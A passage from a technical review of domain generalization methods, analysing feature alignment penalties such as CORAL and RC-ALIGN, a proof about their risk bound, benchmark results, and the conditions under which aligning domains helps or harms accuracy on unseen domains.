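IRM and gradient matching also compare source domains, but IRM compares their best classifiers and gradient matching compares their weight updates, so neither directly requires the features to have the same distribution. However, such methods are not sharply separate from feature alignment. *Moment Alignment* (Chen, Si and colleagues, 2025) groups CORAL with methods that match the second derivatives of the loss across domains. For a linear classifier with squared loss, these derivatives are twice the average products of pairs of features, so matching the features' means and covariances also matches the derivatives.

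### A penalty on the two-cue model

A class-by-class penalty on the two-cue model has an exact solution. The model's output is $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. For label $+1$, its mean is $w_1+2w_2$ in the first source domain and $w_1+w_2$ in the second. The gap is $w_2$, and it has the same size for label $-1$. Adding $\lambda$ times the squared gap to the squared loss changes only one entry in the equations for the best weights:

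$$2w_1+1.5w_2=1,\qquad 1.5w_1+(3.5+\lambda)w_2=1.5 .$$

The solution gives the shortcut a weight, relative to the invariant cue, of

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1}=\frac{1.5}{1.25+\lambda}.$$

The table shows the resulting error rates and the class-conditional distance to the unseen domain, where the shortcut reverses. Distance is measured in within-class standard deviations.

| $\lambda$ | Relative weight of shortcut | Mean source error | Distance to unseen domain | Error on unseen domain |
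|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 4.7% | 1.92 | 55.1% |
| 1 | 0.67 | 5.4% | 1.39 | 39.1% |
| 5 | 0.24 | 9.5% | 0.58 | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.07 | 13.5% | 0.18 | 17.7% |

As $\lambda$ grows, both errors approach 15.9%, the error of the invariant cue alone. The penalty uses no data from the unseen domain but still reduces the distance to it, because the cue that separates the two sources also separates them from the unseen domain. The fourth link in Yeom and colleagues' argument depends on the same cue doing both.

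The penalty's strength depends on how much the shortcut differs between the sources. If its strength differs by $\delta$ and still averages 1.5, the relative weight becomes

$$\frac{1.5}{1+\delta^2/4+\lambda\delta^2}.$$

At $\delta=1$, $\lambda=5$ lowers the relative weight to 0.24. At $\delta=0.1$, the same reduction takes a $\lambda$ of about 525.

In *Quantitatively Measuring and Contrastively Exploring Heterogeneity for Domain Generalization*, Tong, Zhu and colleagues (2023) try to increase this difference by dividing the training images into new domains. They look for a division in which images of the same class have similar features within a domain and different features across domains. They then train a network to produce similar features for images of the same class from different new domains, and different features for images of different classes within a new domain.

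### The alignment loss in RC-ALIGN

Yeom and colleagues call their method RC-ALIGN, for robust compound alignment. Its penalty also works class by class, but it compares each image with class averages instead of comparing two distributions. Let $z$ be the features of an image of class $y$ from domain $i$, let $\mu_{j,c}$ be the average features of class $c$ in domain $j$, and let $d$ be a distance. The loss for that image is

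$$\ell_{\text{align}}=-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\log\frac{e^{-d(z,\mu_{j,y})}}{\sum_{(j',c')\ne(i,y)}e^{-d(z,\mu_{j',c'})}} .$$

The fraction acts like a classifier's probability for one of the averages, with nearer averages getting a higher probability. The loss therefore aligns domains and also pushes different classes apart.

The loss comes from *On Multi-Domain Long-Tailed Recognition, Imbalanced Domain Generalization and Beyond* (Yang, Wang and Katabi, 2022). They study data in which some classes are rare and the rare classes differ between domains. Their method, BoDA, divides each distance by the number of training images of the same class and domain, so that common classes do not dominate. RC-ALIGN uses the version without this correction.

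Yang and colleagues motivated the loss with an experiment relevant to whether shortcuts widen the feature gap. They trained networks with ERM on two collections of digit images, MNIST-M and SVHN, varying only how often each digit appeared in each collection. They tested all networks on the same balanced images from both.

- When all digits were equally common in both collections, accuracy was 90.5%.
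- When some digits were rare, but the same ones in both collections, the features of each digit still lined up across the collections.
- When different digits were common in each collection, the features of the two collections separated, and accuracy was the lowest of the three.

In the last case, an image's appearance reveals which collection it came from, and the collection hints at the digit. Yang and colleagues call this an "undesirable shortcut". The second case also had rare digits, so rarity alone does not explain the separation. The experiment supports the second link more directly than the earlier experiments on trained networks, because Yang and colleagues created the shortcut by changing only the label frequencies. But both collections were training domains, so the experiment shows a gap between sources, not a gap to an unseen domain. Yang and colleagues also show the distances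 only on a two-dimensional map without a fixed scale.

### What Theorem 3.3 establishes

Yeom and colleagues' Theorem 3.3 is meant to connect this loss to the Wasserstein term in their risk bound. For a held-out source domain $i$, it states that

$$\sum_c\pi_i(c)\,W_1(P_{i,c},P_{-i,c})\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}^{(i)}_{\text{DA}}+C_{\text{scat}}+R .$$

The left side is the class-conditional mismatch between domain $i$ and the other sources, averaged over the classes. On the right, $\mathcal{L}^{(i)}_{\text{DA}}$ is the alignment loss for images from domain $i$, and $C_{\text{scat}}$ is the average distance of the other sources' features from their own class averages. $R$ is the diameter of the feature space, which the appendix defines as the largest distance between any two of its points.

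This inequality holds for any value of the alignment loss. Turning one distribution into the other never requires moving probability mass farther than $R$, so the left side is at most $R$. The other two terms on the right can't be negative, because $C_{\text{scat}}$ is an average distance and the loss is an average of negative logarithms of fractions no larger than 1. The theorem would still be true if any other nonnegative quantity replaced the alignment loss, so as stated it gives no reason to think that lowering the loss reduces the mismatch.

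The proof contains a stronger result. It arrives at $R-\log N$, where $N$ is the number of class averages in the denominator of the loss, and then drops $-\log N$ to simplify the statement. Keeping it gives

$$\sum_c\pi_i(c)\,W_1(P_{i,c},P_{-i,c})\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}^{(i)}_{\text{DA}}+C_{\text{scat}}+R-\log N .$$

If an image is equally far from all class averages, every fraction is $1/N$ and the loss is $\log N$. The right side is then $R+C_{\text{scat}}$, which is again uninformative. It becomes informative when the sum of the loss and the scatter falls below $\log N$.

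In PACS, three source domains with seven classes each give 21 averages. The loss leaves out the image's own domain and class, so $N=20$ and $\log N$ is about 3.0. The method scales all features to length 1, so the diameter is $R=2$. Suppose that alignment is perfect, so each class occupies a single point in every domain, and the seven points are as far apart as possible, at a distance of 1.53 from one another. The loss is then 1.78 and the scatter is 0, so the right side is

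$$1.78+0+2-3.00=0.78 .$$

The extra term keeps the theorem from being trivial, since the limit of 0.78 is well below 2. But this limit is loose, because the true mismatch here is 0. The risk bound also multiplies the 0.78 by the Lipschitz constant of the loss.

The paper's pseudocode uses a slightly different loss. It excludes the averages of the image's own class in other domains from the denominator and divides all distances by a temperature $T$. This loss can be negative, so the argument for triviality does not directly apply. Adapting the proof without its $\log N$ term gives an upper limit of $T$ times the loss, plus $C_{\text{scat}}$ and $R$. For the same perfect features, this limit is an uninformative 3.36 at $T=1$ but 0.76 at $T=0.1$. The alignment loss can therefore limit the mismatch, but how tightly depends on details the theorem leaves out.

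### The inner and outer training steps

RC-ALIGN combines the alignment loss with *meta-learning*, which here means choosing weights that still work after a small training step on other domains. Each round of training starts with a batch from every source domain and treats each domain $i$ in turn as if it were unseen:

1. Compute the class averages from the batches of the other source domains.
2. Pair up those batches at random and blend the features of each pair in random proportions. This technique, *manifold mixup*, makes the network behave more smoothly between examples.
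3. Compute the classification loss plus $\lambda_{\text{DA}}$ times the alignment loss on the blended features.
4. Take one gradient step with learning rate $\alpha$ from the current weights $\Theta$ to temporary weights $\Theta'$.
5. Measure the classification loss of $\Theta'$ on domain $i$, and use its gradient to update the original weights $\Theta$.

Steps 1 to 4 are the inner loop and step 5 is the outer loop. Yeom and colleagues chose $\lambda_{\text{DA}}$ from 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2, and searched for $\alpha$ between roughly $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-3}$. To save computation, they used a first-order approximation that ignores how $\Theta'$ depends on $\Theta$ when computing the last gradient. Based on the table figures for Office-Home, training took 1.45 times as long as with ERM.

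As written, this procedure does not minimize the penalized objective from the start of this section. Only the temporary weights move along the gradient of the alignment loss, and the procedure then discards them. If $g$ is the gradient in the inner loop and $H_i$ the matrix of second derivatives of the classification loss on domain $i$, the gradient in the outer loop is approximately

$$\nabla L_i(\Theta')\approx\nabla L_i(\Theta)-\alpha H_i\,g .$$

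The first term, summed over all source domains, is ERM's usual update. The alignment loss affects the lasting weights only through the second term, which is proportional to the small number $\alpha$. This indirect effect may still matter over thousands of steps.

Yeom and colleagues also argue that the inner step reliably reduces the alignment loss. Their proof shows that the combined objective shrinks, but it assumes a condition on the shape of the loss surface that they acknowledge may not hold for deep networks. Even under that condition, the alignment loss can rise. With $\lambda_{\text{DA}}=1$, for example, a step could lower the classification loss from 1.5 to 0.2 and raise the alignment loss from 0.5 to 0.8, which would still reduce the combined objective from 2.0 to 1.0.

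### What RC-ALIGN gains in accuracy

Yeom and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately on VLCS. MLDG, an earlier meta-learning method, represents meta-learning without the alignment loss. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the held-out collections.

| Method | Average accuracy | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.5% | 64.3% |
| MLDG | 77.2% | 65.2% |
| ERM with alignment loss | 79.6% | 66.9% |
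| RC-ALIGN without mixup | 80.2% | 67.4% |
| RC-ALIGN | 81.0% | 68.5% |

Adding the alignment loss to ERM accounts for 2.1 of the 3.5 points gained. Meta-learning adds 0.6 points and mixup adds 0.8. The ablation gives no margins of error, but the paper reports margins of 0.4 to 0.9 points for the full method on individual VLCS collections, so the two smaller gains may be due to chance.

The 2.1-point gain is also uncertain. The figures for ERM and MLDG are the same as in the paper's main comparison, which takes them from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz. The gain therefore includes any difference between the two groups' training setups. A fair test would compare ERM with and without the alignment loss in the same setup.

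The main comparison covers four collections. PCL is another contrastive method, and iDAG searches for causal structure in the features.

| Method | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | TerraIncognita | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5% | 77.5% | 66.5% | 46.1% | 68.9% |
| CORAL | 86.2% | 78.8% | 68.7% | 47.6% | 70.3% |
| BoDA | 86.9% | 78.5% | 69.3% | 50.2% | 71.2% |
| iDAG | 88.8% | 76.9% | 71.8% | 46.1% | 70.9% |
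| PCL | 88.7% | 78.0% | 71.6% | 52.1% | 72.6% |
| RC-ALIGN | 87.5% | 81.0% | 70.9% | 52.6% | 73.0% |

RC-ALIGN has the highest average, 4.1 points above ERM but only 0.4 above PCL. It leads on VLCS and TerraIncognita, while iDAG and PCL do better on PACS and Office-Home. Its gains over ERM also vary within a collection. At one TerraIncognita camera location, accuracy rose from 49.8% to 63.2%, but at another it fell from 56.9% to 54.9%.

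Many of the competing results come from other papers, and the choice of ERM baseline matters most on TerraIncognita. RC-ALIGN has its largest lead there, 6.5 points, but Sazdar and colleagues' more recent ERM networks reached 54.2%, 1.6 points above RC-ALIGN. RC-ALIGN beats those same networks by 1.8 points on PACS and 3.2 on Office-Home.

Yeom and colleagues also tested RC-ALIGN on five datasets in which different classes are rare in different domains. It had the highest average accuracy on all five, 1.3 to 8.6 points above ERM. The test images come from the same domains as the training images, so the gains can't come from a smaller distance to an unseen domain. The loss may improve accuracy by separating the classes better or by letting rare classes benefit from examples in other domains. Either effect could also contribute to RC-ALIGN's gains on unseen domains.

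## When alignment fails or does harm

A penalty that pulls the source domains' features together can also lower accuracy, and in the simplest case the damage follows from counting labels.

### Domains with different label frequencies

Suppose that 50% of the images in one domain have label 1, while in another domain 90% do. A network has learned features with the same marginal distribution in both, which is the aim of CORAL, MMD and DANN. Its classifier uses only these features, so it assigns label 1 to the same share $q$ of the images in each domain. Its error rate is therefore at least $|q-0.5|$ in the first domain and at least $|0.9-q|$ in the second. The two error rates add up to at least 0.4 for any $q$, so if the network makes no errors in the first domain, it misclassifies at least 40% of the second.

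Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a general version that also covers features that match only partly. Let $Y$ stand for the true labels, $\hat Y$ for the predicted ones and $Z$ for the features, with subscripts $S$ and $T$ for the two domains. Let $d$ be the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which obeys the triangle inequality. The argument has four steps:

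1. Go from the true labels of one domain to those of the other by way of the predictions. The triangle inequality gives $d(Y_S,Y_T)\le d(Y_S,\hat Y_S)+d(\hat Y_S,\hat Y_T)+d(\hat Y_T,Y_T)$.
2. The classifier computes its predictions from the features, so the predictions can't differ between domains by more than the features do: $d(\hat Y_S,\hat Y_T)\le d(Z_S,Z_T)$.
3. Within a domain, the frequencies of predicted and true labels can differ only through errors. With error rate $\epsilon_S$, this means $d(Y_S,\hat Y_S)\le\sqrt{\epsilon_S}$, and the same holds for $T$.
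4. Together these give $d(Y_S,Y_T)-d(Z_S,Z_T)\le\sqrt{\epsilon_S}+\sqrt{\epsilon_T}$. Square both sides and use the fact that $(\sqrt a+\sqrt b)^2\le 2(a+b)$.

The result is

$$\epsilon_S+\epsilon_T\ \ge\ \tfrac12\big(d(Y_S,Y_T)-d(Z_S,Z_T)\big)^2 .$$

*A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018) adds that this holds when the labels differ between the domains at least as much as the features do.

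The bound is loose. For the frequencies above, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the label distributions is 0.147 bits. With perfectly matched features, the two errors must therefore add up to at least 7.3%, while the direct count gave 40%. The same steps work with the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. The error rate then replaces its square root in step 3, and the bound becomes

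$$\epsilon_S+\epsilon_T\ \ge\ d_{\text{TV}}(Y_S,Y_T)-d_{\text{TV}}(Z_S,Z_T),$$

which gives exactly 40%.

*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes from the result that better alignment increases the joint error, and calls algorithms of this kind "fundamentally flawed" when label frequencies differ. That is too strong for partial alignment. In the example, features that identify the label perfectly still differ by 0.4 between domains, so alignment can reduce the distance from 1 to 0.4 without forcing any error. Some error becomes unavoidable only when the distance falls below 0.4.

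In domain generalization, both of the domains being aligned can be sources. The mix of species differs between camera locations in TerraIncognita, so a strong penalty on differences between their marginal feature distributions directly conflicts with the classification loss.

Comparing features class by class removes this conflict, because the marginal distributions can then differ as much as the label distributions do. Yeom and colleagues' RC-ALIGN already does this, so Zhao and colleagues' bound counts against marginal penalties but not against RC-ALIGN.

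### Aligning the wrong cue

Equal label frequencies don't make marginal alignment safe. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) gives an example with points in a square, where both coordinates run from −1 to 1. The label is 1 if the second coordinate is positive. The source points fill the upper left and lower right quarters of the square, and the target points fill the other two.

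A network that can keep only one coordinate can classify both domains without error if it keeps the second. If it keeps the first, it can still classify the source perfectly, because the two coordinates always have opposite signs there. In the target they always have the same sign, so the same rule misclassifies every point.

Each coordinate has the same marginal distribution in both domains, so source error and marginal mismatch are zero for both choices. An alignment method therefore has no basis for selecting the good one. Johansson and colleagues point out that no other method could choose correctly from these data either, since the labeled source points and unlabeled target points fit both rules equally well.

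Comparing the source and target separately for each class would distinguish the two coordinates. Among points with label 1, the first coordinate lies between −1 and 0 in the source and between 0 and 1 in the target, with a Wasserstein distance of 1 between the two distributions. For the second coordinate, the distance is 0. But this comparison requires target labels, or a second labeled source in which the first coordinate has a different relationship to the label.

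Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, tested alignment methods on images with known shortcuts. Despite the title, each experiment has a single source. It combines three of the four groups in a dataset, and the remaining group is the target:

- *Waterbirds*: the target is waterbirds on land, with 56 unlabeled training images.
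- *CelebA*: the target is blond men, with 1,387 unlabeled images.
- *ColoredMNIST*: the task is to tell the digit 0 from the digit 1, and the target is green zeros, with 2,998 unlabeled images.

In part of each source, the shortcut always holds. For instance, every bird on land is a landbird, and no man has blond hair. The alignment methods have the advantage of also training on the unlabeled target images, which domain generalization doesn't allow. MK-MMD is MMD with several kernels, and CDAN is DANN with a domain classifier that also receives the label classifier's predictions. The table gives accuracy on the target group.

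| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | ColoredMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, source only | 48.4% | 35.5% | 0.9% |
| CORAL | 50.9% | 31.7% | 1.7% |
| CDAN | 46.2% | 24.6% | 1.2% |
| MK-MMD | 45.1% | 27.7% | 2.8% |
| DANN | 35.8% | 23.5% | 0.9% |
| Kim and colleagues' method | 87.3% | 85.0% | 7.5% |

On CelebA, all four alignment methods scored 3.8 to 12.0 points below ERM. On Waterbirds, three of them scored 2.2 to 12.6 points below ERM, and CORAL's small lead over ERM is within its margin of error. On ColoredMNIST, every alignment method failed almost completely, as did ERM.

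Kim and colleagues say this happens because marginal matching often aligns the background, gender or color instead of the features that determine the label. Their experiment can't separate that explanation from the effect of label frequencies, because every target image has the same label. If a fifth of the source images show waterbirds, a network with perfectly matched features and no source errors would classify only a fifth of the target images as waterbirds, even if it didn't use the background.

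Their own method uses no alignment. They train a network on the source with ERM, freeze its features, and fit a linear classifier to each of ten random subsets of the source. Mixtures of the ten classifiers' predictions then serve as labels for training a final classifier on the target images, so that it holds up under the worst mixture and small shifts in the features. Accuracy on Waterbirds was 38.9 points higher than with ERM, even though the features were unchanged, which fits the view that the fault lies largely in the classifier.

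That gain may be overstated. A classifier that labeled every bird a waterbird would score 100% on this target, and the comparison doesn't include the other groups. Kim and colleagues also chose each method's settings using ten labeled target images per class. When the target has only one class, this favors settings that predict that class too often. When they chose their own method's settings without target labels, it still scored 83.3% on Waterbirds and 76.0% on CelebA.

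### A shortcut that never varies

A class-by-class penalty depends on differences between the sources. In the two-cue example, when the shortcut was equally strong in both sources, every distance between them was zero, but ERM's error on the unseen domain rose to 61%. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies how much the sources must differ before any method can find the invariant cues.

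Their model resembles the two-cue example, but with more dimensions and a numerical label $Y$. An input has $d$ dimensions, of which $k$ carry the invariant cues and the other $d-k$ carry shortcuts. In source $e$, the shortcuts equal $\mu^{(e)}Y$ plus noise, where the vector $\mu^{(e)}$ contains the strength of each shortcut.

If $\mu^{(e)}$ is the same in every source, no method can identify the invariant dimensions, however many examples there are. All sources then have the same joint distribution of inputs and labels, so any given set of dimensions predicts the label equally well in every source. Zhou and colleagues' theory concerns invariant prediction, but the argument also applies to alignment penalties.

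When the sources do differ, the amount matters. Let $\gamma$ be the largest difference between two sources in the strength of any shortcut. With $K$ sources, the critical number of examples per source is

$$n^*=C\,\frac{k(d-k)}{K\gamma^2},$$

where $C$ depends on the noise and on how the inputs vary. With more than $2n^*$ examples, some method recovers the invariant dimensions with an error that shrinks as $n$ grows. With fewer than $n^*/2$, every method has a worst-case error above a fixed constant. Halving $\gamma$ quadruples the number of examples required. The penalty weight in the two-cue model grew in the same way as the difference between the sources shrank.

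The theorem also requires every shortcut, and every combination of shortcuts, to vary between sources. Differences between $K$ sources span at most $K-1$ directions, so the theorem needs at least one more source than there are shortcut dimensions. The three training domains in a PACS test could therefore expose at most two shortcut dimensions. Zhou and colleagues note that fewer sources can suffice if the shortcuts vary in a structured way.

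Their experiments on artificial data use 16 shortcut dimensions and only four sources, so the theorem does not cover them. The results still agree with its conclusion. When $\gamma$ rose from 0.1 to 0.6, the share of selected features that were invariant rose from 20%, the level expected from random choice, to 100%. Using ten times as many examples raised the share from 70% to 100%.

The evidence from images is harder to interpret. On a version of ColoredMNIST, Zhou and colleagues varied $\gamma$, the difference between the sources in how often color disagrees with the label. As $\gamma$ rose from 0 to 0.8, accuracy on the worst combination of label and color rose from 54% to 76% for ERM and from 61% to 84% for IRM. However, if two equally large sources differ by 0.8, color matches the label in only 40% to 60% of the pooled images, which alone would improve ERM. IRM's lead at $\gamma=0$ must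 also have another cause, because its penalty cannot detect a shortcut that is equally reliable in every source.

On CelebA and Waterbirds, all sources shared a strong shortcut in the "low diversity" setting and had none in common in the "high diversity" setting. Those runs vary both the strength of the shortcut and how much can be learned about it from the sources.

The obvious response is to collect more varied sources. To check whether this is needed, Zhou and colleagues suggest training a network with ERM, measuring how strongly each feature correlates with the label in each source, and comparing those correlations across sources. Small differences suggest that the sources are too similar, although they could also mean that there is no shortcut.

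Another possible response is to divide the images into new domains, as Tong and colleagues do. Even a shortcut that matches 85% of the labels in every source has exceptions, and putting those exceptions in a separate domain makes the match rate differ between domains. But in ColoredMNIST one could just as well separate the images whose digit disagrees with the label, and the digit would then look like the shortcut. The division therefore has to rely on some assumption about which cue to distrust.

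Even with enough variety, a practical algorithm can still fail. On artificial data designed to be hard, the best efficient method needed up to 27 times as many examples as a search through every possible set of features. Zhou and colleagues also prove that in some cases no efficient algorithm can find an invariant cue that exhaustive search would find. They assume that a related search problem is hard and use specially constructed data, so the proof doesn't show that ordinary image collections have this difficulty.

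### The price in source accuracy

Even a penalty that suppresses the right shortcut can hurt transfer, because the shortcut may still be predictive in the unseen domain. In the two-cue model, a penalty weight of 20 reduced the error from 55% to 18% on an unseen domain where the shortcut reverses. The same penalty increased the error from 3.6% to 13.5% when the shortcut kept its average strength in the unseen domain.

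Sener and Koltun (2023), in *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk*, argue that specialized methods often lose to ERM because they perform worse on the source domains. Performance on unseen domains equals performance on the source domains minus the gap between the two, so a method that narrows the gap can still do worse on unseen domains if its source performance drops by more. In their reanalysis of published WILDS results, CORAL had a smaller gap than ERM on seven of nine datasets, but ERM scored higher on unseen domains on seven of the nine.

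They propose to minimize the penalty only among networks that already minimize the source risk:

$$\min_\theta\ \text{Penalty}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta\in\arg\min_{\theta'}R_S(\theta').$$

Large networks can fit the training data in many ways, so the penalty can still affect which solution training reaches. In practice, the method keeps the size of ERM's update for each weight and sets only its direction. The deviation it allows from ERM's gradient shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt t$ as training goes on, so the last steps are close to ERM.

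The table shows scores on source domains, then unseen domains, for five of the seven datasets tested. The datasets contain camera-trap images, tumor images from hospitals, molecules, Amazon reviews and Python code. Each dataset uses a different measure, and higher scores are better.

| Dataset | ERM | CORAL | CORAL with the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 47.0 → 31.0 | 43.5 → 32.8 | 48.1 → 34.6 |
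| Camelyon17 | 93.2 → 70.3 | 95.4 → 59.5 | 95.5 → 75.2 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 27.8 → 27.2 | 18.4 → 17.9 | 28.3 → 25.8 |
| Amazon | 57.3 → 53.8 | 55.1 → 52.9 | 56.6 → 53.7 |
| py150 | 75.4 → 67.9 | 70.6 → 65.9 | 75.4 → 68.3 |

Lost source accuracy fits the Amazon and Python results well. CORAL's score dropped less than ERM's on unseen domains, but it started lower and ended lower. On Camelyon17, CORAL had a higher source score than ERM and a much larger drop. Lost source accuracy can't explain that failure, but the failure is consistent with the poorer features that Galstyan and colleagues found after the hospitals' features had moved together.

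A small gap is also weak evidence of good transfer, because a network that guesses at random has no gap. On the molecules, the constraint widened CORAL's gap from 0.5 to 2.5 points, but its score on unseen domains rose by almost 8 points.

CORAL did better with the constraint than without it on all seven datasets. Sener and Koltun write that the constrained version beat ERM on six, but their table shows five, because it trails slightly on both Amazon and the molecule dataset. Some of its leads over ERM are smaller than the variation between runs. On DomainBed, the constraint raised CORAL's average from 67.5% to 68.2%, compared with 66.6% for ERM. Training is slower because each step needs a separate gradient for every domain in the batch, and on Camelyon17 a pass through the data took 72 minutes instead of 19.

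Sener and Koltun say that their approach doesn't suit problems where the lowest source error requires misleading information. In those problems, the shortcut is the better predictor. In the two-cue model, only one pair of weights minimizes the source risk, and it relies on the shortcut. The constraint allows only that pair, so the penalty has no effect. On DomainBed's ColoredMNIST, CORAL raised accuracy only from 51.5% to 52.5%, which is still about the score of a network that relies on color. The remedy can help when the invariant cue is sufficient but training still produces a model that relies on the shortcut.

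### Differences worth keeping

Alignment penalizes any difference between domains, but Johansson and colleagues point out that variables whose distributions differ across domains are often critical for prediction.

Suppose that in every hospital, 70% of patients over 60 and 10% of younger patients have a disease. One hospital's patients are 20% over 60 and another's are 80%. Age is an invariant cue because it has the same relation to the disease everywhere. Predicting the disease only for patients over 60 gives an error of 14% in the first hospital and 26% in the second, or 20% on average. Without age or any other cue, the same prediction has to be made for everyone, and the average error is at least 40%.

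A marginal penalty would discourage the network from using age, and so would a class-by-class penalty, the usual remedy for unequal label frequencies. Among patients with the disease, 64% are over 60 in the first hospital and 97% in the second. Among those without it, the shares are 8% and 57%. These class-conditional distributions differ because the hospitals admit different patients, even though the risk at a given age is the same in both. IRM would not discourage the use of age, because the best classifier based on age is the same in both hospitals.

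The differences a method should remove therefore depend on how the data are generated. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (2022) defines a class of domain shifts in which the invariant part of the data has a precise meaning, then derives conditions under which each family of methods does or doesn't learn that part.

Johansson and colleagues suggest a weaker requirement than equal distributions. If the source contains enough examples of every kind of input that occurs in the target, a classifier can learn what to do with each kind, whatever its frequency. They measure only how much of the target lies where the source has too few examples. In their two illustrations, this measure is 0 when the source covers the target completely and 0.33 when it doesn't. But the MMD is *larger* when coverage is complete, so an MMD penalty would push harder for alignment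 where it is less needed. In the hospital example, both hospitals treat patients of both ages, so they don't have to resemble each other.

CORAL may have done worse on the molecules because alignment removed useful information. The task is to predict how a molecule behaves in biological tests, and each domain contains molecules with the same core structure. CORAL scored 9.4 points below ERM on source structures and 9.3 below on unseen ones. A molecule's core plausibly affects its activity, so features that hide the core would lower scores on both. Sener and Koltun attribute the lower scores to difficult optimization, and the results fit either explanation.

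Zhu and colleagues provide more direct evidence that domain information can be useful. They got a small gain on Amazon reviews by adding other reviews by the same person. A method that hides the reviewer's identity from the classifier loses that gain.

### Where alignment can be expected to help

The same methods that failed on Waterbirds and CelebA did much better when Kim and colleagues applied them to ordinary digits from MNIST, SVHN (house numbers) and USPS (postal envelopes). These images had no planted shortcut, and the unlabeled target images included 100 of each digit. CORAL reached 75.4% accuracy against ERM's 59.6% from SVHN to MNIST, 90.4% against 63.4% from MNIST to USPS, and 75.9% against 60.4% from USPS to MNIST. DANN also beat ERM in all three cases, but MK-MMD did not in any. With only ten target images of each digit, CORAL's gains shrank to between 4 and 22 points, and DANN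 fell below ERM from USPS to MNIST.

These results and the failures above suggest when an alignment penalty should improve accuracy on an unseen domain:

- The classes are about equally common in all source domains, or the penalty compares features within each class.
- The features of a class would be the same in every domain if the network ignored the shortcut. This is plausible for a digit in different handwriting but false for the ages of patients in different hospitals.
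- The shortcut's relation to the label differs clearly between the sources, and each source has enough examples of each class to reveal the difference.
- The same shortcut changes in the unseen domain, by enough to make relying on it worse than giving it up.
- Another cue predicts the label well, and the network can learn it.

Researchers can check the label frequencies and the differences between sources before training, but they can't tell from source data alone how the shortcut will behave in the unseen domain. In the two-cue model, that behavior determines whether the same penalty removes most of the error or nearly quadruples it.
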